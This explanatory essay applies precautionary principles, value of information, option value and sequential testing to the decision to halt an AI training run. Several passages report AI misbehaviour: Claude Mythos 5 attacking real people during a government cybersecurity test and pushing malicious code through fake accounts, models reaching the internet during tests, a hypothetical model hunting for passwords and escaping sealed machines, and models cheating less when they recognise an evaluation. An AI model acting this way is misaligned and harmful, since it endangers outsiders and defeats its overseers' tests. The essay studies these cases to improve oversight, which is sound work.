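The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that a badly chosen precautionary principle can forbid the remedy it recommends, and he makes avoiding this a condition of using one. His book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. People then choose a safety target, count any failure to meet it as harm, and look for the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice. Steel also requires *proportionality*, which combines consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that recommends a remedy must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest remedy that passes this test.

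Suppose the developers in the defensive example count a loss of 100 or more as harm, and rule out any option whose probability of harm could be 0.3 or higher. Continuing causes harm if the system is bad, and the probability of that could be as high as 0.5. Halting causes harm if the system is good, and the probability of that could be as high as 0.9. This version of the principle forbids both options, so Steel would reject it. If the developers raise the probability threshold to 0.6, the principle forbids only halting, and they continue.

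This answers Sunstein's objection, because a principle that passes the test cannot prohibit the precaution it recommends. But the result depends heavily on the safety target. If the developers count only losses of 120 or more as harm, halting no longer causes harm, and the principle consistently recommends halting even at a threshold of 0.3. Moving the target from 100 to 120 reverses the decision without any new evidence about the system. In the original example, where halting loses nothing, a threshold of 0.3 leads to halting under either target.

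Efficiency matters more for an ordinary alarm. If rolling the run back a few days would remove the password-searching habit, the developers should not abandon the whole run. But a less drastic remedy is acceptable only if it meets the safety target, and the developers may not know whether the habit is gone or the model has merely stopped showing it in tests.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strong principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, but they apply it only to threats of *ruin*, meaning total and irreversible loss, such as human extinction. The harm must also be systemic, meaning that it spreads instead of staying local, and fat-tailed, meaning that a single extreme event can outweigh all the others combined.

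Part of their argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. If each exposure has a probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin after n independent exposures is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If every large training run carried a 1% chance of ruin, a hundred runs would carry a 63% chance. A company that accepts one such run because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next.

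This arithmetic assumes that the risk does not fall fast enough from run to run to keep the total low. If developers learned enough from each run to halve the risk of the next, from 1% to 0.5% and so on, the total would stay below 2% however many runs they carried out. Whether they learn that fast is an empirical question, and they can't learn anything from a run that ends in ruin.

The argument also depends on the size of the loss. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite gain can outweigh even a tiny probability of ruin. If the developers replaced −150 with minus infinity, every member of the committee would vote to halt, even at q = 0.1.

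But infinite losses also create problems. If halting carried some chance of ruin too, both options would be worth minus infinity and neither would rank above the other, which is Sunstein's objection again. By the same measure, a cure that lasted forever would be infinitely good, but the argument treats all gains as finite.

The paper partly answers the first difficulty. It treats some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. It also favors removing the source of a threat over preventive measures that add something new to a complex system, since these may bring new systemic risks. By this reasoning, halting an AI system is better than building another AI to defend against it. That seems persuasive when the developers' own system is the main threat, but less so when attackers already have dangerous tools, because halting does not remove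 them.

Taleb and colleagues also use the distinction between local and systemic harm to reply to the charge of paralysis. Someone who dies crossing the road does not cause everyone else to die, and other people may learn from the mistake. Taleb and colleagues would manage small amounts of nuclear power by weighing costs and benefits, because accidents stay fairly local and engineers have studied them closely. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. Their critics would dispute how they apply the principle to crops, but the principle as they use it does not forbid every new technology.

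In the halted-run example, the conditions for ruin hold less clearly during training than after release. While the model runs on sealed machines, its mistakes stay local and the developers can still delete it. Once it has copied itself elsewhere or people everywhere depend on it, harm could spread and become irreversible. An alarm about passwords matters partly because a model that obtains them might escape the sealed machines. Nobody has the data to show whether the possible losses have fat tails. Taleb and colleagues argue that this uncertainty should make people more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme losses more likely.

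### Can precaution allow trade-offs?

Most defenders of precaution do not want to forbid every increase in the risk of catastrophe, however small the increase and however large the benefit. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that they cannot allow exceptions without contradicting other reasonable principles. His theorem has four premises, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, examines in turn:

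- *Precaution*: if two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes whose likelihood is not negligible, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other.
- *Dominance*: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, do not prefer the other.
- *Ordering*: preferences are complete, so that any two acts can be compared, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
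- *Trade-offs*: a worse balance among the ordinary outcomes can be exactly offset by some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of catastrophe.

Stefánsson's version of the proof makes the conflict easier to see. It drops dominance and requires only that a benefit can *at least* make up for some increase in catastrophic risk. Suppose "sufficiently more likely" means five percentage points. Stopping the run today leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each further week of training adds two points along with benefits large enough to make up for them. One more week is therefore at least as good as stopping, a second week is at least as good as the first, and a third at least as good as the second. By transitivity, training for three more weeks is at least as good as stopping today. But it carries a 16% chance of catastrophe, six points more than stopping, so the precaution premise requires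 the developers to stop. They cannot obey both. (The percentages are only for illustration, since the proof needs nothing more precise than comparisons of likelihood.)

Defenders usually reject the trade-offs premise. Steel objects that people who can only sort outcomes into groups such as "good" and "catastrophic" cannot say which changes exactly offset each other. Boyer-Kassem thinks the premise begs the question, because the point of precaution is that catastrophes differ in kind from ordinary losses, so someone who accepts the precautionary principle has already rejected the premise.

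Stefánsson's weaker premise avoids Steel's objection because it does not require an exact balance. It also allows for values that people cannot compare precisely, as long as some large gains are clearly worth some small increases in risk. Stefánsson points out that most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer road deaths and better medical diagnosis. Someone can consistently reject even the weaker premise, but they must then hold that no such benefit could ever justify any non-negligible increase in the risk, which is a position few boards could follow.

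Boyer-Kassem also attacks the precaution premise, which compares only the most likely catastrophe from each act. Suppose continuing could end in catastrophe in one way, with probability 0.2, while a crash programme could do so in five separate ways, each with probability 0.1. The premise favours the crash programme, although the programme's total risk of catastrophe is 0.5. If the developers describe the five ways as one, with probability 0.5, the premise favours continuing. Stefánsson replies that states with the same outcomes should be merged, and that the premise should apply only where each act has a single possible catastrophe.

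Peterson maintained his claim in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in a published response. Another of those objections was that the theorem requires people to know the possible outcomes, but they often don't know them when they most need precaution. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart has since extended Peterson's results to cases of deep uncertainty and incommensurable values, which defenders had thought were exempt.

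A defender could instead set a fixed limit and reject any act whose chance of catastrophe exceeds the limit when an alternative stays below it. This avoids the conflict with transitivity but creates another problem. Suppose the limit is 5% and a company plans ten independent training runs. A fast method carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per run and a slow one 0.1%. If each run is judged separately, both methods are under the limit, so the company may choose the fast one each time for its greater benefits. But if the ten runs are judged together, the fast method carries a risk of about 9.6% and the slow one about 1%, so the principle requires the slow method.

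Stefánsson considers this a serious practical defect, because regulators would have to assess every run they might ever approve at once. But it may fairly describe how risks accumulate, and a regulator could handle it by giving each company a total risk budget. The difficulty would then be dividing that budget among runs that nobody has planned yet.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a way to be cautious while still counting the costs of precaution. Her rule starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that unlikely improvements count for less. Continuing the halted run would then be worth

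−150 + 250 × (1 − q)²

At q = 0.3 this is −27.5, so the developers halt, whereas ordinary expected value is +25. At q = 0.2 it is +10, so they continue. If the possible gain were 300 instead of 100, they would continue even at q = 0.3. Under a strong precautionary principle, the larger gain would make no difference.

Buchak argues that people who choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This would apply to developers whose system affects people they cannot consult. The rule gives every option a number, so it cannot conflict with transitivity. But it needs a single value for q, so the developers would have to combine it with one of the rules for unknown probabilities.

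### The precautionary case for halting AI

Some researchers want governments to apply precaution to AI development as a whole, without waiting for an alarm in a particular run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely, which might take decades.

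The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ total calculations and require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The limit is deliberately low because, according to the proposal, nobody can reliably predict how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. The proposal also calls for stopping before a system with such capabilities exists, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

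A limit on calculations would not be enough on its own, because the number needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could match one that now needs 27 times as many calculations. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

In the three-part analysis, the harm is human extinction, the evidence includes expert estimates of around a 10% chance, and the remedy is a halt. The burden of proof falls on those who want to resume. Conditions for lifting the halt might include a research field with years of success in making AI systems behave as intended, and wide agreement that its methods would work on far more capable systems.

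Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but this part of the case may not need a precautionary principle. At q = 0.1, ordinary expected value favours halting if the loss is more than nine times the gain, and many people would say that the loss from extinction is that large. A precautionary principle matters more in setting the limit on training, where nobody has a credible probability to use.

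One reply is that forgone benefits are also harms. A treaty that delayed a cure by twenty years could cost many lives, and Gardiner's second condition fails for anyone who cares greatly about such gains. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss and would reduce it by keeping existing AI in use and allowing specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, so the guaranteed minimum would be better than a world without AI. They also admit that governments could use powers gained under the treaty for authoritarian ends, though they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of such abuse. Under Steel's consistency requirement, they would have to judge both dangers by the same standard of evidence.

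Rival developers are the other main difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Suppose that when one company abandons its run, there is an 80% chance that a rival finishes an equally risky system. At q = 0.5, continuing is worth −25 and halting is now worth −20 instead of 0, so the advantage of halting falls from 25 to 5.

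They answer that the halt must be global, with inspectors to check how companies use AI chips and sanctions against countries that break the rules. They concede that the political will for this did not exist in 2025 and that a secret project might escape detection. If leaders suspected one, they might have to weigh the danger of leaving it unopposed against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

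## What waiting and testing are worth before an irreversible step

Under the rules so far, developers choose between continuing and abandoning a run based on the evidence they already have. Often they can collect more evidence first, for example by pausing the run to test the half-trained model. The *value of information* is how much better they expect to do by learning something before they choose.

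No test can be worth more than finding out for certain whether the system is good or bad. Developers who knew this would continue with a good system, for +100, and abandon a bad one, for 0, so their expected value would be 100(1 − q). The value of this perfect information is 100(1 − q) minus the expected value of the better of their two options without it.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
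| Expected value with perfect information | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Best expected value without it | 75 (continue) | 25 (continue) | 0 (abandon) |
| Value of perfect information | 15 | 45 | 50 |

The value of the information peaks at 60 when q = 0.4, where continuing and abandoning are equally good without it. The committee member at 0.1 intends to continue and wants the information to avoid a 10% chance of losing 150, while the member at 0.5 intends to abandon the run and wants it for the chance to save a good system.

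### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose a more realistic test flags 80% of bad systems and 20% of good ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged system is bad:

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q))

Suppose there are 1,000 systems and q = 0.3, so 300 are bad. The test flags 240 of the bad systems and 140 of the 700 good ones, so 63% of the flagged systems are bad. That is above 0.4, so the developers abandon any flagged system. Only 60 of the 620 systems that pass are bad, so the developers continue with any system that passes. They gain 100 from each of the 560 good systems that pass and lose 150 on each of the 60 bad ones, for an average gain of 47 per system over all 1,000. Without the test they would continue with every system and average 25, so the test is worth 22 per system.

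| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bad system after a flag | 31% | 63% | 80% |
| Probability of a bad system after a pass | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| What the developers do | Continue either way | Abandon only if flagged | Abandon only if flagged |
| Value of the test | 0 | 22 | 25 |

At q = 0.1, the test is worth nothing because neither result would change the decision. Good systems are so common at that value that most flags are false alarms. The same is true for any q below 1/7.

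If pausing to run the test loses 10 units of value, committee members who put q above about 0.21 want to pause and those who put it below do not. They might settle this disagreement by improving the test instead of arguing about q. Every member would want to pause for a test that caught the same 80% of bad systems but flagged no more than 2% of good ones.

### Good's theorem

None of these values is negative. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* credits Savage with the same result and extends it to uncertain evidence.

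Let P(s, e) be the probability that the system is in state s and the test gives result e, and let v(a, s) be the value of option a in state s. The best that the developers can expect is then

- without the test: maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) v(a, s)
- with the test: Σₑ maxₐ Σₛ P(s, e) v(a, s)

With the test, they can choose the best option for each result instead of one option to cover every result. For any given result, the best option is at least as good as the single option, so the total over all results is at least as large. The totals are equal only if one option is best whatever the result, as at q = 0.1. The philosophers Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the results to American states. A government that picks the best tax system for each state cannot do worse, by its own measure, than one that imposes a single system on all of them.

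The proof relies on five conditions:

- The evidence costs no money, time or opportunities.
- Collecting it does not affect anything on which the success of the options depends.
- The developers maximise expected utility.
- They revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and know beforehand that they will.
- They will learn exactly one of a list of results that exclude each other and cover every possibility.

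A test during a halted run usually uses resources, which the developers have to subtract from the test's value. It can also do harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack, through software, real people who had no part in the test.

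Philosophers have also challenged the less practical conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. One kind of counterexample involves people who are more cautious than expected utility allows, such as those who follow Buchak's rule from the previous section. At q = 0.2 they value continuing at +10. Suppose they are offered a free but weak test that flags half of all systems, and that 23% of flagged systems are bad, compared with 17% of those that pass. After a flag they would value continuing at −1.8 and abandon the run. Before testing, however, that plan gives them a 50% chance of 0, a 41.5% chance of +100 and an 8.5% chance of −150, which they value at −7.2 under their rule. Since this is worse than the +10 from continuing without the test, they would decline it.

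Another counterexample involves inexact observation. An unmarked clock has a hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, they can tell from a glance only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so they now think an even number twice as likely as an odd one, although 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so someone who looks before betting on "odd" or "even" will always favour the losing bet. The last condition excludes this case because what the observer might learn from different positions overlaps. Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of perception is disputed, because it implies that people cannot tell exactly what they have learned.

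They propose a safer principle, which is to make the action depend on the answer to a question whenever doing so is free. The developers could program the computers to stop the run if the test flags the model, without anyone reading the result. "Continue whatever the result" is also an available program, so Buchak's cautious developers could choose it and lose nothing. Aversion to ambiguity can also make people refuse free evidence, for reasons related to planning over time.

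### When models recognise the test

The calculations also assume that the developers know how often the test catches bad systems. If the test catches only 40% of them and still flags 20% of good ones, its value at q = 0.3 falls from 22 to 4. At q = 0.5 its value falls from 25 to 0, because a system that passes still has a 43% chance of being bad, so the developers would abandon it whatever the result.

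A test is less likely to detect a bad system if the system recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. Models now routinely suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

A model can recognise a test without behaving any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 for not clearly enough separating recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal states, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figure does not show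 whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. If runs are independent, five runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one case of cheating at the 34% rate, but only a 30% chance at the 7% rate. Testers would need 29 runs to get back to 88%. More runs would not expose a model that never cheated when it recognised a test. peralice calls the results tentative, and they come from one task. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a different, ordinary-looking task with exploitable flaws.

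An OpenAI paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), provides contrary evidence. Telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their behaviour, but telling them what the evaluation was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved their scores in opposite directions. All six models in the study also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, which suggests that evaluations can flag good systems as well as miss bad ones. If the original test flagged 50% of good systems instead of 20%, its value at q = 0.3 would fall from 22 to 1, even though it still caught 80% of bad ones.

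Developers may not know why a model behaved well in a test, because a clean result could come from improved training or from the model noticing the evaluation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about which of these explains why newer models behaved better.

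Misjudging a test's accuracy can make using it worse than not testing. For example, the member at q = 0.5 might believe that the test catches 80% of bad systems when it really catches 40%. After a pass, this member thinks the chance of a bad system is 20% and continues, expecting +50. The chance is really 43%, and continuing is worth about −7. Following the test yields −5 on average, compared with 0 for abandoning the run without testing. Good's theorem still holds by the member's own probabilities, but those probabilities rest on a mistaken view of the test's accuracy.

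Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation. The arithmetic here supports treating flags and passes differently. With the weakened test, a flag doubles the odds that the system is bad, while a pass cuts them by only a quarter, compared with three quarters before.

### Quasi-option value

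A test can inform a step only if it comes first. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a step is irreversible and people will learn more by waiting.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government that can either clear a forest for farming or preserve it. Clearing is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the government waits and the forest proves valuable, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If the forest proves less valuable, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. By waiting, the government can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, instead of committing today to one course for both.

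The same reasoning applies to the halted run once continuing becomes irreversible, for example because the next stage puts the model on the open internet. The developers can continue now, or they can pause, run the original test (which flags 80% of bad systems and 20% of good ones), and decide next month. Restarting lowers the payoff by 10, so resuming after the pause yields +90 if the system is good and −160 if it is bad.

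*Quasi-option value* is the expected value of pausing with the test minus that of pausing without it. At q = 0.3, developers who pause and learn nothing will resume and expect 90 − 75 = 15. Those who pause and test will resume only after a pass, and expect 0.56 × 90 − 0.06 × 160 = 40.8. The quasi-option value is therefore 25.8, slightly more than the 22 in the earlier calculation because developers also avoid the cost of restarting when the test flags the system.

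| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.18 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 75 | 55 | 25 | −25 |
| Pause, learn nothing, then decide | 65 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Pause, test, then decide | 65 | 53.3 | 40.8 | 20 |
| Quasi-option value | 0 | 8.3 | 25.8 | 20 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 0 | 0 | 15.8 | 20 |
| Best choice now | Continue | Continue | Pause | Pause |

At q = 0.18 the quasi-option value is positive, but the developers should still continue, because the chance to learn is worth less than what they would lose by delaying. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who wrote in a passage quoted in *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) that irreversibility makes a project less beneficial, but that people should still weigh the remaining benefits against the costs as usual.

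The last line of figures uses a different concept, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took from finance in their 1994 book on investment. They compared an investment opportunity to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Their option value is how much more the opportunity is worth if the investor can either decide now or wait and learn first than if the investor must decide now or never. At q = 0.3 that is 40.8 − 25 = 15.8.

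Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on a correction by Mensink and Requate to show that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value generally differ. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, had argued that they are formally equivalent. Quasi-option value measures what the test adds for developers who have already decided to pause. Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures what the chance to pause and test adds for developers who would otherwise have to make a final decision today, so it includes the cost of delay. At q = 0.3 the two values differ by 10, which equals the cost of restarting.

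Traeger also gives the correct decision rule for each. With quasi-option value, the developers need one more quantity, which Traeger calls *simple option value*: what they gain from being able to resume later even if they learn nothing. They should continue now only if

value of continuing now − value of never continuing > quasi-option value + simple option value

At q = 0.18, the left side is 55 and the right side is 8.3 + 45 = 53.3, so they continue. In Dixit and Pindyck's version, any positive value means they should pause. A zero is less informative because it can mean either that they should continue now or that they should never continue.

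Developers who have worked out the whole table would count quasi-option value twice if they also added it to the case for pausing, because the line for pausing and testing already includes it. Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate benefit to add to it.

We have little evidence about how much waiting to learn is worth in practice. The OECD describes research on forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

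Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD's example is climate policy, where delaying expensive measures avoids spending that governments cannot recover but lets warming build up. Similarly, a paused training run may never resume. If the chance of that were above 39%, the member at q = 0.3 would do better to continue immediately. The member at q = 0.5 would still pause, because the only good alternative is to abandon the run, which gives up its potential benefits for certain.

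### Learning by going ahead

The discussion so far has assumed that the developers learn by waiting. Freeman objected in 1984 that people can sometimes learn only by taking the step, in which case the prospect of learning favours taking it. J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently that year. Fisher and Hanemann conceded the point and called this kind of learning *dependent learning*. Their example was oil companies that cannot tell whether there is oil under the Californian seabed until they drill.

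But they thought development provides the needed information less often than it seems to. Exploratory wells reveal the benefits of drilling, but the uncertainty in most environmental decisions is about what will be lost. People can study that without destroying anything, for instance by testing the medicinal properties of a forest's plants before clearing it. They also asked how much development the information requires. Freeman had assumed that any development at all would reveal everything, in which case a small amount is enough, such as a few wells rather than a whole oil field.

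In the halted run, what matters is how much damage could happen before the developers learn the answer. Let x be the probability that a bad system has already done its irreversible damage by the time further training reveals that it is bad. If the developers train on and stop as soon as they find out, they expect

100(1 − q) − 150qx

When x is 0, going ahead is equivalent to running a perfect test at no loss. When x is 1, the answer always comes too late, and the formula gives the ordinary value of continuing, 100 − 250q. The member at q = 0.5 prefers continuing to train over pausing for the test if x is below 0.4, and the member at q = 0.3 does if x is below about 0.65.

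These figures favour going ahead, because they rest on the assumption that continued training eventually reveals the truth, while the test can give wrong results. Even so, they suggest that the argument "we can only learn by building it" is strong when x is small, as it may be while the model runs on sealed machines. After release, when copies are running in thousands of places, x may be close to 1, and then what the developers learn is useful only for the next system.

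### What each can teach

While a run is paused, the developers can study the model they have and the records of what it has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million stored transcripts for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four break-ins the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, so one search of the existing records was not enough.

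Researchers can also put an existing model back into a past situation and vary the details. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with simulated copies of the AISI test. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This finding required no further training of the model. Meanwhile, other laboratories may publish better tests. This is the kind of learning Arrow and Fisher had in mind, because it arrives whether or not the run continues.

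However, developers cannot learn from a frozen model how a habit develops with more training. To learn whether the search for passwords will fade or grow, they have to train a model. They might train a smaller one, as OpenAI did while its largest run was on hold, but then they have to judge whether the larger one would develop the same way. Other facts appear only in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between evaluations and production only because the models were already in production.

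Waiting and testing will not resolve every doubt. As the OECD puts it, if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". Neither a month of tests nor a month of training will show how a system affects the world over fifty years, though either might reveal a fault that would make the long run bad. Disagreements about which outcomes are good are even harder to resolve.

A pause can still be worthwhile if the developers learn nothing about the system but use the time to install safeguards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that after the attack by Mythos 5, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. If a pause in the halted run cut the loss from a bad system by 50, resuming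 at q = 0.3 would be worth 30 after the cost of restarting, compared with 25 for continuing at once. At q = 0.5, resuming would still be worth −10, so that member would want a test as well.

### Does expected learning justify more caution now?

In Arrow and Fisher's model, people who expect to learn more always have at least as much reason to wait as people who expect to learn less. This result depends on the step being irreversible. When people can choose how much to do in each period and adjust later, the prospect of learning can make them less careful today.

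Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should use less now of a good that may cause future damage, such as a possibly toxic substance, if they expect scientists to gradually find out how bad the damage is. People who will know more later can adjust their use then, so they have less need to hold back now. But they may learn that they must cut back sharply, and a prudent person would use less now to leave room for that.

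They found that expecting to learn more leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. Both are calculated from u, the curve that relates consumption to wellbeing. Absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much someone dislikes a gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how much an uncertain future makes them save.

For the curve economists use most often, u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c. The condition is therefore γ + 1 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. Economists commonly assume values of 1 or more. At 1, the prospect of learning makes no difference, and above 1 it justifies using more of the good today. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible".

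Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, later examined irreversibility and expected learning together, which brings the economics of precaution closer to option value. A developer's board that reasons "we will understand these systems better next year, so we should train less this year" has a good argument if some of this year's training leads to steps it cannot reverse. If it can reverse them all, the argument works only for people with unusually low aversion to risk.

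## Repeated checks and rules for stopping early

Developers can test a model at every checkpoint they save during training. Each extra check makes them more likely to catch a bad system, but also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm over twenty independent checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Developers who halt at the first flag would therefore halt most of their harmless runs.

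Evaluators could demand stronger evidence at each check before halting a system. If each check had only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over twenty checks would be about 5%. But a stricter threshold also leaves more bad systems running, so a stopping rule has to balance the two kinds of error.

### Wald's test

*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test, in which investigators collect cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the two actions. They decide beforehand how much risk of each kind of error they will accept.

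Suppose the developers give the half-trained model a series of trials in which it could search for passwords it doesn't need. They would accept a model that does this in 1% of trials, but not one that does it in 3%. They will tolerate a 5% chance of halting the acceptable model (a false alarm) and a 10% chance of passing the unacceptable one (a miss). The test then works as follows:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
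2. After each trial, multiply the ratio by the probability of that result at the 3% rate, divided by its probability at the 1% rate. An incident multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.
3. Halt the run if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18.
4. Pass the model if the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.105.
5. Otherwise, run another trial.

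Three incidents in a row at the start raise the ratio to 27, which is enough to halt the run, as are any three incidents within the first 22 trials. A model passes after 111 trials without an incident. Each incident cancels out about 54 clean trials, so a model with one incident needs 165 clean trials to pass.

The test takes roughly 200 trials on average if the true rate is 1% or 3%, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need nearly 400. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either rate. The test can take longer at rates between these two, averaging around 300 trials at about 1.8%, where the results favour neither hypothesis.

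If good systems misbehave in 1% of trials and bad ones in 3%, the test result would also settle the committee's disagreement in the halted-run example. A ratio of 18 raises the most optimistic member's q from 0.1 to 0.67, well above the 0.4 at which abandoning becomes the better choice. A ratio of 0.105 lowers the most pessimistic member's q from 0.5 to about 0.1, well below that threshold. Incidents in both of the first two trials would give a ratio of 9, which already raises the optimist's q to 0.5. Whether to halt then or keep testing depends on how much further trials cost, which Wald's error rates do not take into account. The calculation also assumes that the developers know both rates of misbehaviour, which they may not.

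If the true rate is 1%, each trial multiplies Wald's ratio by an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however many trials there are. Ville's inequality then implies that there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the ratio *ever* reaches 20. Developers who halt the system only if the ratio reaches 20 can therefore check the ratio after every trial, and stop or continue testing for any reason, while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

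Newer "anytime-valid" methods give the same kind of guarantee for estimates as well as tests. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends them for monitoring AI systems already in use and notes that some versions raise an alarm only when performance gets worse. That matters if every alarm leads to an expensive halt.

### How medical trials handle repeated looks

Doctors and statisticians routinely decide whether to halt a trial before they know if a treatment helps or harms. Large trials usually have a data monitoring committee, though American rules require one only for certain emergency research. The committee is a group of outside experts who review the results at intervals. It recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial (Hall Render, *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024).

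*The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999) describes how these committees work. Members should have no investments in the sponsor and should not represent it or the investigators. Usually nobody else sees the results for each treatment while the trial is running. This secrecy also protects the trial, since doctors who see a promising early difference may stop enrolling patients or enrol only some of those eligible, which would distort the final comparison.

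Committees usually check the results after each new group of patients rather than after every patient. A common measure of the evidence is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments are equal. By convention, the result of a single analysis counts as statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

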